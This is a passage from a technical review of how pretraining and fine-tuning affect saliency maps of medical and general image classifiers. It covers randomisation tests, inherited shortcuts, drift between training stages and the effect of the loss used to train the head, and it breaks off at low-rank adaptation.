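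They started from two versions of VGG-16, one with the usual ImageNet weights and one trained to tell women's brain scans from men's. They fine-tuned each version to five depths, from a single block of convolutional layers (a group between two pooling steps) to the whole network, and froze the remaining layers. Their accuracy measure is the same as Relevance Rank Accuracy, applied to the absolute values of the map.

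At each depth they trained 15 networks with different seeds and analysed only the ones with the highest test accuracy. The published article's experiments section says they selected three, but the results and a figure caption say five, so five seems more likely. This selection leaves out the weaker runs, so the results don't show how much the maps vary across ordinary fine-tuning runs.

The comparison used 2,371 test images that all the networks had classified correctly. The ImageNet networks had less accurate maps with every saliency method when only one or two blocks were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning more blocks generally improved the maps, though for some methods the improvement levelled off or reversed slightly at the fourth block.

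Oliveira and colleagues explain the poor maps by the features that the frozen layers retain. An ImageNet network has learned to respond to objects such as cats and dogs, which never appear in a brain scan. Many saliency methods work backwards through the whole network, so these features affect the map even if they contribute little to the correct answer. For an input gradient this follows from the chain rule. If $J_l$ contains the derivatives of layer $l$'s outputs with respect to its inputs, and $w$ contains the derivatives of the class score with respect to the last layer's outputs, then

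$$\nabla_x S = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_L^\top\, w$$

Each frozen layer's factor in the gradient still uses the ImageNet filters. Fine-tuning can adjust the other factors to compensate, but there are fewer of them when most layers are frozen.

It is less clear which layers caused the problem. According to the article, the shallowest setting fine-tunes the network "up to the first max-pooling layer", which would mean the layers nearest the image. Developers normally unfreeze the last layers first. If the description is correct, the frozen layers were the later ones, which fits the explanation about cats and dogs. But Oliveira and colleagues also conclude that the findings challenge the popular view that a network's first layers are useful across different kinds of images. That conclusion would make more sense if the first layers had stayed frozen.

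### What changed when accuracy was equal

The networks pretrained on ImageNet classified the lesions more accurately than those pretrained on brain scans. More accurate networks also tended to have more accurate maps, which gave the ImageNet group an advantage in the first comparison. Oliveira and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with five networks of similar accuracy for each checkpoint and depth. In this second comparison, the networks pretrained on brain scans had better maps with every saliency method.

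Selecting networks with similar accuracy can introduce bias. If one group is generally more accurate, the selected networks may be unusually weak for that group and unusually strong for the other. A network that trained badly could have poor maps for reasons unrelated to its checkpoint. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because the ImageNet networks already had worse maps at the two shallowest depths before matching, when they were the more accurate group.

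The conditions for pretraining on brain scans were nearly ideal, because the scans came from the same collection as the test images and were prepared the same way, though they showed different people. A hospital with a small dataset will rarely find such a close match. The experiment also used only one checkpoint for each kind of pretraining, so it cannot separate the effect of the pretraining images from the peculiarities of those two sets of weights.

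The experiment included no networks trained from scratch. The only network without pretraining had random weights and no training, and it classified half the images correctly, as guessing would. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of pretraining data affects the maps, but does not show whether either kind of pretraining is better than none.

A map can score low on accuracy in this experiment and still represent its network correctly. Suppose one pixel shows a lesion on top of the brain tissue, and its neighbour shows only tissue of the same brightness. A network can isolate the lesion by subtracting the neighbour, and a correct map will then give the neighbour a negative value. Because the accuracy measure uses absolute values, it treats the neighbour as a bright pixel in the wrong place. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that background pixels may help their networks in this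 way. They also found that individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even when the network was highly accurate, so a good average is a poor guide to the quality of one patient's map.

### Other comparisons from medical imaging

In mammography, fine-tuning seems to have made the maps of two models more alike. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two published models, GMIC and GLAM, both trained on mammograms from New York, on 1,712 Australian cases, half of them with cancer. It compared the two models' maps before and after fine-tuning.

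When two radiologists had almost perfect agreement on a cancer's location, the similarity of the models' maps rose from 0.932 to 0.961. When they had poor agreement, it rose from 0.899 to 0.947.

The similarity measure compares histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness but not where they are. The strips (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) have identical histograms and therefore a similarity of 1, although their bright pixels are at opposite ends. Scores also tend to be high when both maps are mostly dark. If 90% of the pixels in each map fall into the darkest category, the similarity is at least 0.90, however much the bright areas differ.

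A second measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, fell from 0.153 to 0.097 in the group with almost perfect agreement, which also means that the maps became more alike. This measure accounts for position if Jiang and colleagues calculated it pixel by pixel, but their description does not make clear whether they did.

The share of cancerous lesions that the models located correctly rose from 71.2% to 86.5% for GLAM and from 72.3% to 89.7% for GMIC. Maps that mark the lesion more often also tend to agree with each other more often, so the increase in similarity may result from better accuracy.

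This study compares localisation accuracy and agreement between architectures before and after models adapted to new clinics and machines. It includes no scratch-trained networks or repeated runs with different seeds, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning makes maps more repeatable.

In *Deep Learning Assessment for Mining Important Medical Image Features of Various Modalities*, Apostolopoulos, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2022) compared pretrained and scratch-trained networks on a wider range of medical images, but did not compare their maps. The 11 datasets included X-rays, skin photographs and microscope images. The researchers trained several networks from scratch and also used the same designs with frozen ImageNet features and a new classifier.

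Most of the networks classified images more accurately when trained from scratch. Xception's accuracy, for instance, rose from about 34% to about 91% on one set of cell images. VGG19 did better with frozen features, and a modified VGG19 that Apostolopoulos and colleagues designed performed about equally well either way. They treated differences below two percentage points as ties because repeated runs varied by about that much.

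They take these results as a sign that training from scratch finds features of medical interest. However, they show only selected Grad-CAM maps from the modified VGG19 and do not compare maps between the two training methods. Some of these maps highlight plausible areas, while others, particularly for COVID-19 in CT scans, also highlight irrelevant ones. The numerical results measure only classification accuracy. They were also obtained with frozen features, and full fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap.

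### The missing measurement of visual noise

The evidence on visual noise is limited to a few descriptions of example images. Oliveira and colleagues describe Deconvolution maps as particularly noisy, especially with ImageNet weights. Deconvolution passes the network's output back towards the image and keeps only positive values at each ReLU step. In their example, the bright pixels formed a regular grid over the brain. The maps showed the lesions more clearly when the model was pretrained on brain scans and fine-tuned enough.

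A regular grid often comes from how a network shrinks its feature maps, but both versions of VGG-16 shrink them the same way. The difference must therefore come from the weights. But both sets were pretrained, so the example suggests only that some kinds of pretraining lead to noisier maps than others.

Cedro and Chlebus likewise describe the pixel-level maps of their pretrained ResNet-50 as visually noisy, but they show no comparable figure for a scratch-trained model. Their localisation scores can't show which maps are noisier, because a map with speckle confined to the animal still gets a perfect score on Relevance Rank Accuracy.

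*Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps of the same face from a custom network trained from scratch and from a pretrained one. The pretrained network's map covers a broad area of the upper face, while the scratch-trained network's is concentrated near the eyes. A broad map isn't necessarily noisy, and the comparison covers only one face and two different architectures, whose last feature maps may differ in resolution.

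Grad-CAM is a poor choice for studying visual noise because its enlarged maps always look smooth. They can still be unstable. Arun and colleagues point out that a change in one cell of a 10 by 10 grid can alter the enlarged map considerably.

Total variation would be a suitable measure of noise in pixel-level maps. Herdt and colleagues used it on several saliency methods, but not to compare pretrained networks with scratch-trained ones. Cedro and Chlebus's experiment already has most of what such a comparison needs, with three scratch-trained and three pretrained ResNet-50 networks for each dataset. The COVID-19 X-rays would be the best place to start, because both groups classify them almost perfectly. A firm answer would need more seeds, and the training schedules of the two groups would still differ.

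## How far do the maps of a fine-tuned model depend on features learned in pretraining?

Fine-tuning usually changes a network's early layers only a little and its later layers much more, so part of any saliency map still depends on features from pretraining. The size of that part is unknown, because nobody appears to have separated it from the part that fine-tuning added. The evidence comes mostly from measuring features, randomising weights, and following a known shortcut from the pretrained network to the fine-tuned one.

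### Which layers change

In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas (2024) took three networks pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each on photographs of animals, which resemble ImageNet, on photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and forests, and on pictures of fruit against a white background. After each epoch, they measured how far the feature maps had moved from the original network's feature maps for the same images. The table shows the average distance, where 0 means no change.

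| Network | Animals | Scenes | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.345 | 0.330 | 0.921 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.436 | 0.576 | 0.796 |
| ResNet50 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.749 |

Early layers consistently changed less than later ones, and the distances tended to grow during training, with one exception. Neyshabur and colleagues had found the same pattern across layers on chest X-rays, using CKA. Later work cast doubt on CKA's reliability, so it helps that two other measures show the same pattern.

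Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues attribute the large distances for fruit to the white background, which is rare in ImageNet. However, they fine-tuned on fruit with steps ten times larger than those they used for the other two datasets. Larger steps move a network further from its checkpoint whatever the images show, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the data.

They also drew individual feature maps. In a VGG19 fine-tuned on scenes, two early filters kept highlighting much the same parts of a forest photograph through 15 epochs. In a ResNet50 fine-tuned on fruit, one filter first highlighted an onion and later the white area around it. These are selected examples, but the second shows that where a filter responds can change during fine-tuning, as well as how strongly.

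### Unchanged layers and useful layers

A layer may stay close to its pretrained values because the new task needs its features, or because little in training pushed it to change. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish these explanations using retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They compared layers with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted combinations of two layers' outputs that correlate most strongly.

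In a large network such as ResNet-50, the lowest layers stayed close to their starting point even when it was random. A fine-tuned layer's similarity to the pretrained checkpoint is therefore weak evidence on its own that the network reuses pretrained features. Pretrained weights stayed clearly closer to their starting point than random ones did only in the lowest two layers or stages.

Runs from the same checkpoint also resembled each other mainly in these layers. For the first convolution of ResNet-50, the CCA similarity was 0.865 between two fine-tuned runs and 0.647 between two scratch-trained ones. In the last block, the values were 0.313 and 0.276. (The 0.647 also suggests that the near-zero similarity Neyshabur and colleagues reported for the first layers of scratch-trained networks reflects their measure or their networks, and is not a general rule.)

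Raghu and colleagues then copied the pretrained weights into only some of the layers and initialized the rest randomly. Copying the first convolutional layer alone gave the largest single gain in training speed. Artificial Gabor filters, which are striped patterns of various widths and angles, worked just as well there. A saliency map that depends on the first layer therefore need not depend on anything specific to ImageNet, since a formula can generate the same filters.

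Some of the benefit of pretraining did not depend on learned features. Raghu and colleagues initialized each layer with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights. This removed every learned filter, but training was still faster than from the usual random weights.

The effect of pretraining also depends on the amount of target data. With the full retina dataset of about 250,000 training images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC only from 96.4% to 96.7%. With 5,000 images, the AUC rose from 92.2% to 94.6%. In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) found across several medical datasets that transfer helps in most cases and that feature reuse plays an important role in its success. If a hospital fine-tunes on a few thousand images, the network and its maps probably depend more on the pretrained checkpoint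 than the large-dataset results in *Transfusion* would suggest.

### When old features show in the map

Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, looked at the maps directly. Each image showed two digits side by side. They trained one network to name the left digit, then retrained only its output layer to name the right digit.

When the two digits were unrelated, the Integrated Gradients maps of the first network highlighted almost nothing in the right half. The maps of the retrained network highlighted parts of the right digit, but most of the highlighting stayed on the left, which was now irrelevant. Averages over 1,000 images showed the same strong reliance on the old features.

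The simplest model in their paper shows why. It computes a single feature from the pixels, $w^\top x$, and multiplies it by an output weight $v$. Retraining the output layer replaces $v$ with $v'$, so the input gradients before and after are

$$\nabla_x S = v\,w, \qquad \nabla_x S' = v'\,w$$

The new map is the old one multiplied by a constant, for any new task. A real network has many features, and the new output layer can weight some more heavily than others, but it cannot remove an irrelevant pixel from a feature that also responds to relevant ones. Oliveira and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the poor maps of their partly frozen networks.

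Scratch-trained networks also have leftovers, which come from their random initial weights. Mohamud and Brink trained fully connected networks, which have no sliding filters, on the left digit alone. The maps also highlighted the unrelated right digit, because training had not removed the initial weights attached to it. When they set those weights to zero at the start, the highlighting mostly disappeared, and accuracy on one dataset rose from 97.76% to 98.13%. These leftovers should differ between seeds, whereas leftovers from a pretrained checkpoint can appear in the same place in every run, which can make maps more repeatable but less relevant.

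Fine-tuning a whole network should change its maps mainly in the later layers. The only layer-by-layer comparison of this kind, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), uses recordings of brain activity (EEG). It compares fully fine-tuned transformers with versions in which only the head was trained. Their attention maps, which show how strongly each block draws on different parts of the input, were almost identical in the early blocks. For a model called REVE, the maps began to differ consistently at block 16 in one task and at block 6 in another, and never clearly diverged in a third. However, attention maps do not measure influence on the output, and results may differ for images.

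The kind of pretraining can also affect the maps. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares image networks tuned on captions with networks tuned on class labels. Maps from the caption-tuned networks were slightly more concentrated and showed slightly less activity in the background, for both right and wrong predictions.

### The randomisation test

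A map can depend on pretrained features only if it depends on the network's weights, and for some methods it hardly does. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a randomisation test for this dependence in 2018. A researcher draws a map with the trained network, then replaces the learned weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and adding the next layer down at each step until no learned weights remain. After each step, the researcher redraws the map and uses a similarity measure to compare it with the original. In a second version, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

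Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and on smaller networks. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which computes an input gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, failed. Its maps stayed practically the same even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

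The result for Grad-CAM is less clear than this verdict suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, so the SSIM results alone would not support a pass. This similarity may partly reflect SSIM's bias towards smooth maps over noisy ones, which Binder and colleagues later showed.

A random network can produce a recognisable outline of a bird. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network of one convolutional layer, followed by ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. Inside a uniform area, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, which units are active changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces edges whatever values the filters have.

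They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't learn anything about the digits that would help with new images, yet its Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted the digit in a plausible way.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. It notes that SmoothGrad passes, although its map of a randomised network looks like the output of a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. Herdt and colleagues tested maps by deleting parts of the image in the order the map ranked them. Maps from a fully randomised ResNet34 still did slightly better than random maps, so the architecture alone contributes something.

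In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) conjectured that low-level features from the lower layers dominate many saliency maps. If so, the maps of a fine-tuned network would mostly reflect the checkpoint it started from, because fine-tuning changes the lower layers least. However, this was an earlier version of the work. The final paper replaced it and was more favourable to input gradients, and neither version tested fine-tuned networks.

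### Randomising a pretrained and a scratch-trained network

Cedro and Chlebus applied a variant of the test to both kinds of ResNet-50. They chose ten layers at random, randomised them, and correlated the new maps with the old ones, ignoring the sign of the correlation. The table shows how much correlation remained on the pet photographs.

| Method | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
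|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.407 | 0.096 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.006 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.199 | 0.004 |
| Input gradient | 0.152 | 0.002 |
| Feature Permutation | 0.143 | 0.014 |

The pretrained network's maps lost more with every method. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that pretraining strengthens the link between the maps and the learned weights. This is reassuring in one respect, because it means the architecture alone did not produce the pretrained network's maps.

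Replacing a layer's weights with random values erases what it learned in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the loss could come from either. The test therefore does not show that the maps depend on pretrained features. Nor does it show that the pretrained network's maps are better, and the localisation scores gave no consistent evidence that they were.

The difference may also reflect how many layers each network uses. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, found that many blocks of a ResNet trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 could be reset to fresh random weights with little loss of accuracy. More blocks were sensitive to this in networks trained on ImageNet. They observed that a big network relies on only a few critical layers when its task is easy. Cedro and Chlebus trained their networks to separate just two classes, so the scratch-trained ResNet-50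 may have made little use of many blocks that the pretrained one had already used for ImageNet's thousand classes.

Another possible cause is the scale of the weights. A scratch-trained layer starts with weights at the usual random scale and may still be near that scale after training. If pretrained layers are further from it, replacing their weights with fresh random ones would disturb the pretrained network more than the scratch-trained one, even without the loss of learned features. A researcher could check this by using random weights with the same mean and variance as the layer they replace, as Raghu and colleagues did for a different purpose.

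Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of the test images and measured how much the maps changed. For input gradients, the distance between the original and shuffled maps was 0.003 in the scratch-trained network and 0.082 in the pretrained one. This distance grows with the size of the gradients, so a network with larger gradients would score higher even if the pattern in its maps changed no more than in the other network's. Both tests used only 32 photographs per seed and a single architecture.

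### Resetting layers to their pretrained values

The randomization test would be much more informative for transferred networks if the researcher reset a layer to its weights from the pretrained checkpoint instead of to random weights. This would remove what fine-tuning added to the layer but keep its pretrained features. If the map hardly changed, fine-tuning of that layer would have contributed little to it.

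No published study appears to have reset the layers of a fine-tuned image network to their pretrained values and compared the saliency maps. In the closest precedent, Zhang and colleagues reset layers of trained networks either to their values before training or to fresh random values, and compared the effects. In a small network for handwritten digits, fresh random values in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while returning a layer to its own starting values seriously reduced accuracy only for the first layer. The choice of replacement values can therefore reverse the conclusion about a layer. But these networks began from random weights, and Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, not saliency maps.

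For a class activation map, resetting the whole backbone gives an exact division. Let $A_k$ be the feature maps after fine-tuning, $A_k^{0}$ those of the checkpoint, and $w_{kc}$ the weights of the fine-tuned head. Then

$$M_c = \underbrace{\sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k^{0}}_{\text{pretrained features}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_{kc}\,(A_k - A_k^{0})}_{\text{change from fine-tuning}}$$

In the earlier 2 by 2 example, feature maps of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2) with weights 1 and −0.5 gave the class activation map (4, 0, 0, −1). If the first feature map was (2, 0, 0, 2) in the pretrained checkpoint and the second was the same, the pretrained part of the class activation map is (2, 0, 0, 1) and the change from fine-tuning is (2, 0, 0, −2).

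The class score is 0.75 with or without the change because the average of the map stays the same. A test based on scores or accuracy would show no effect from fine-tuning on this image, even though fine-tuning moved all the positive evidence into one corner.

This division is limited because the fine-tuned head learned its weights for the fine-tuned features, so combining it with the pretrained ones creates a network that was never trained as a whole. It is useful to also train a new head on the frozen pretrained checkpoint, which shows the map that pretrained features can support by themselves. If the model uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using stored averages, the researcher must restore those averages along with the weights.

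A problem with resetting one layer at a time is that the effects need not add up. Zhang and colleagues could reset many layers of a ResNet152 individually without harm, but resetting them all together gave poor results. A layer's contribution to the saliency map would likewise depend on which other layers had already been reset.

### Inherited shortcuts

A checkpoint can also pass on shortcuts. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences and tennis balls, and networks trained on it associate those classes with a mesh pattern and a round yellow shape. CIFAR-10 has neither class. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) pasted the mesh or the yellow shape onto CIFAR-10 test images. This shifted the predictions of fine-tuned networks heavily towards particular classes, whether or not the backbone had been frozen, but did not affect networks trained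 on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

They also planted shortcuts. In one experiment, the pretraining photographs often showed people next to dogs but never next to cats. They then fine-tuned the network on 485 photographs of each animal, with no people in them. Even after full fine-tuning, a person in the photograph still pushed the network's predictions towards "dog".

A linear model explains how this can happen. Suppose it has one weight per pixel and fewer training images than pixels. Each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of a training image $x_i$ to the weights, so after fine-tuning

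$$w = w_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i a_i x_i$$

for some numbers $a_i$. If a pattern $u$ has no overlap with any training image, meaning that $u^\top x_i = 0$ for all of them, then $u^\top w = u^\top w_{\text{pre}}$. The model responds to the pattern exactly as it did before. The target data can be free of the shortcut and still do nothing to remove it.

Fine-tuning on data that contains the pattern can remove a model's reliance on it. Salman and colleagues planted a yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, and later added it equally to images of every class in the target dataset. This corrected the shortcut when all layers could change, but only partly when the backbone was frozen. Full fine-tuning also weakened the shortcut without the added squares, and in that setting most of the other architectures they tried were more resistant than their standard ResNet-18. Wang and Russakovsky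 (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They confirmed that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with a negligible loss of performance.

### Can a saliency map show an inherited shortcut?

Salman and colleagues found the shortcuts without saliency maps, by altering images and observing the predictions. A map might have revealed them, depending on the image and the saliency method.

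Suppose pretraining gives a two-pixel linear model the weights (0.8, 0.5), and the second pixel is black (0) in every target image. Fine-tuning can then change only the first weight, say to 0.3, so the input-gradient map is (0.3, 0.5). This map is brightest at the second pixel, even though that pixel is always black in the target data. For this model, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so it gives the second pixel a score of zero. Both maps describe the model correctly, but only the input-gradient map shows the weight left over from pretraining.

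Class activation maps and Grad-CAM behave more like the second. If a feature map responds only to yellow squares, it is zero everywhere in an image without one and adds nothing to the saliency map, however large its weight. Input gradients can also miss the feature in deep networks, because the gradient through an inactive ReLU unit is zero. An ordinary set of target images may therefore give sensible maps even when the network has inherited a strong shortcut. In the paired-digit experiment, the leftover features were visible because the old digit was present in every image.

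Even a map that clearly highlights a shortcut does not show whether the network learned it in pretraining or fine-tuning. The ResNet50 filter's shift from the onion to the white background came from something in the fruit dataset, not from ImageNet. Comparing the filter's maps with those of the checkpoint would help to distinguish the two cases. Training a network from scratch on the same images would also help, because a shortcut that appears in both the fine-tuned and scratch-trained networks cannot come from the checkpoint alone.

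## How much do the maps change with the stage and method of fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can change a saliency map considerably, even when the network classifies the image correctly before and after. In the most detailed experiment, the average overlap between maps from two stages of the same training ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, depending on the network and the saliency method. Even a seemingly minor change, such as using a different loss to train the head, can move the bright areas while accuracy stays almost the same.

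### Before and after unfreezing the backbone

Elangovan and Ting fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the head for ten epochs, then all layers for ten more at a tenth of the learning rate. The table compares the maps from epochs 8 and 19 on the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both epochs.

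| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

A different network ranked first on overlap (IoU) under each of the two saliency methods, although all three networks had an AUC above 0.99 by the end. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of model and method, and that a result from one method should not be presented as a general property of the network.

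The ranking also depends on the measure, since using correlation reverses the order with both methods. InceptionV3's LayerCAM maps, for example, have the highest overlap but the lowest correlation. Elangovan and Ting describe ResNet50V2 as universally unstable, but it would have ranked first with both methods if they had chosen correlation as their primary measure.

A change in the size of the bright area could explain part of this. When one mask lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger, so a bright area that doubles in size around the same peak scores only 0.5. ResNet50V2's Grad-CAM++ maps spread out more than any others during fine-tuning. Their centre also moved by about 14% of the image diagonal, but the centre of InceptionV3's maps moved just as far.

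### How firm is the reversal?

The averages in the table depend heavily on tuberculosis. Elangovan and Ting averaged the results within each class and then weighted the classes by how rare they were. Tuberculosis, with only 141 of the 3,354 test images, received a weight of 0.528, while lung opacity received 0.062. Averaging within classes already removes the effect of class size, so these weights make rare classes count for more than common ones.

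InceptionV3's lead over DenseNet201 on LayerCAM falls from 0.08 to 0.03 when the published averages for the five classes are weighted equally. In the significance tests, the lead is 0.019, an effect that Elangovan and Ting call negligible. DenseNet201 has a clearer lead on Grad-CAM++, at 0.11 with equal weights. Pneumonia is the only class for which the more stable of the two networks depends on the method. With both methods, DenseNet201 is more stable on normal and COVID-19 images, and InceptionV3 is more stable on tuberculosis and lung opacity images.

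Their recommendation of DenseNet201 also depends on how the overlaps are weighted. They propose a score that subtracts the variance between methods from the average overlap, and report 0.736 for DenseNet201 and 0.675 for InceptionV3. The same formula gives 0.694 and 0.705 when applied to the weighted overlaps in the table above, which puts InceptionV3 first. The reported scores are consistent with averages that count every image equally.

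It is also puzzling that the two methods differ so much for InceptionV3. Its maps came from the last feature maps, which the standard network averages and passes to a single layer of weights. With such a head, the gradient for feature map $k$ is $w_{kc}/HW$ in every cell, so LayerCAM reduces to

$$L_c(u,v) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_k \max(0, w_{kc})\,A_k(u,v)$$

After rescaling, Grad-CAM++ should give nearly the same map as LayerCAM, because it is roughly equivalent to Grad-CAM with positive gradients. But on COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Either the head was more complex than assumed here, or the difference came from the rare, enormous weights that Lerma and Lucas found in Grad-CAM++. Two implementations of the same method might therefore also lead to different conclusions about which network is stable.

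Elangovan and Ting appear to have trained each network only once, as they report no seeds or repeat runs. Their standard deviations measure the spread across images, and their p-values below 0.001 also come from comparing images, so neither can show whether a second DenseNet201 would drift by a similar amount. The networks also had different amounts left to learn at epoch 8. InceptionV3's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two stages, while DenseNet201's stayed at about 0.94.

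### Why drift does not measure repeatability

Suppose a pixel has the value $E_r$ at the early stage of run $r$ and changes by $D_r$ by the end, so that its final value is $F_r = E_r + D_r$. The variance of the final value between runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \mathrm{Var}(E) + \mathrm{Var}(D) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(E,D)$$

This formula does not include the average size of the drift. A pixel that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in every run has a large drift, but the finished maps agree perfectly. If the pixel instead stays at 0.2 in one run and at 0.9 in another, there is no drift, but the runs disagree.

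Comparing only two epochs also doesn't show whether the maps changed abruptly when the backbone was unfrozen or slowly over the second stage. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks text classifiers' explanations across epochs to find the first point after which they change little. This point often came before validation accuracy peaked. The paper suggests that stopping training there could preserve robustness, although a proposal to remove that suggestion was left in the draft. Elangovan and Ting saved their networks after every epoch, so changes in the X-ray maps could be tracked the same way.

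### Objections to the claim

Elangovan and Ting want journals and regulators to require researchers to test at least two saliency methods. Some researchers might argue that one method is enough if it suits the network and the task. Elangovan and Ting reply that there are no agreed rules for matching methods to networks, and that Grad-CAM is popular in medical imaging mainly by convention. These are good reasons to test more than one method.

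Another objection is that changing maps do not matter as long as the predictions stay accurate. They answer that clinicians lose trust when maps of the same disease highlight different regions. That concern is reasonable when two methods are applied to the same finished network. It is less convincing for drift during training, because a hospital normally sees maps only from the finished network, not from epoch 8.

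They partly accept the objection that saliency methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree, and they think this makes it even more important to name the method and use several. But the objection also weakens their case for preferring DenseNet201. Its average overlaps were similar with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which means that its maps drifted by similar amounts under both methods, but the two methods could still highlight different parts of the same X-ray.

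### The loss that trains the head

Even with a frozen backbone, the maps depend on how the head is trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained heads on identical frozen backbones with two losses, cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual choice when each image has one label, turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and is common when an image can have several labels.

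They tested localisation by placing images of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of a map's positive weight fell on the image of the right class. In a grid of four images, a map with its weight spread evenly would score 25%. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 with layer-wise relevance propagation. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO pretrain models on unlabelled images, and CLIP trains them to match images with captions.

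| Pretraining | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 9% | 32% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Binary cross-entropy improved localisation for every backbone. Where Gairola and colleagues report accuracies, these differed by less than one percentage point between the two losses. They conclude that how the head is trained matters more than the kind of pretraining. The table does not support this for relevance propagation, because the scores vary more within each column than between the two losses.

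The likely explanation is that cross-entropy leaves part of the head undetermined. The probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. A head can therefore add the same set of weights $\Delta w_k$ to every class without affecting its predictions or its loss. The class activation map does change:

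$$M'_c(u,v) = M_c(u,v) + \sum_k \Delta w_k\,A_k(u,v)$$

In the earlier 2 by 2 example, feature maps of (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2) with weights 1 and −0.5 gave the map (4, 0, 0, −1). Adding 2 to the second weight of every class changes the map to (4, 0, 0, 3) but leaves every probability the same. The bottom right corner, which previously counted against the class, is now almost as bright as the top left. Gairola and colleagues constructed two heads for a real network that also give the same probabilities as each other, and these scored 65.7% and 11.9% on the grid test.

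This freedom also affects repeatability. If $a$ is the vector of pooled features, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the loss for the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c - t_c)\,a$. Both $p_c$ and $t_c$ sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the classes' weights at its random starting value, so two seeds can leave different patterns in the maps, however many images the developer uses. The effect should be largest with few classes, because random values average out over many. Binary cross-entropy removes the freedom, since raising the score of a wrong class increases the loss. Gairola and colleagues did not compare seeds, so whether binary cross-entropy makes maps more repeatable in practice is untested.

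The benefit also depends on the saliency method. Binary cross-entropy raised Grad-CAM's score from 16% to 42% on the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels, but did not consistently improve it on the ResNet-50s pretrained without labels. The gains for vision transformers ranged from less than 1 point to about 16 points, depending on the method and the pretraining.

Replacing the single-layer head with a deeper one made of ordinary layers improved accuracy but often worsened localisation on the grid test. Deeper heads made of B-cos layers, which encourage the weights to align with their inputs, usually improved both. With a three-layer B-cos head, the Integrated Gradients score for DINO rose from 70% to 89%, and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%.

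### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Developers often adapt large transformers without changing all their weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

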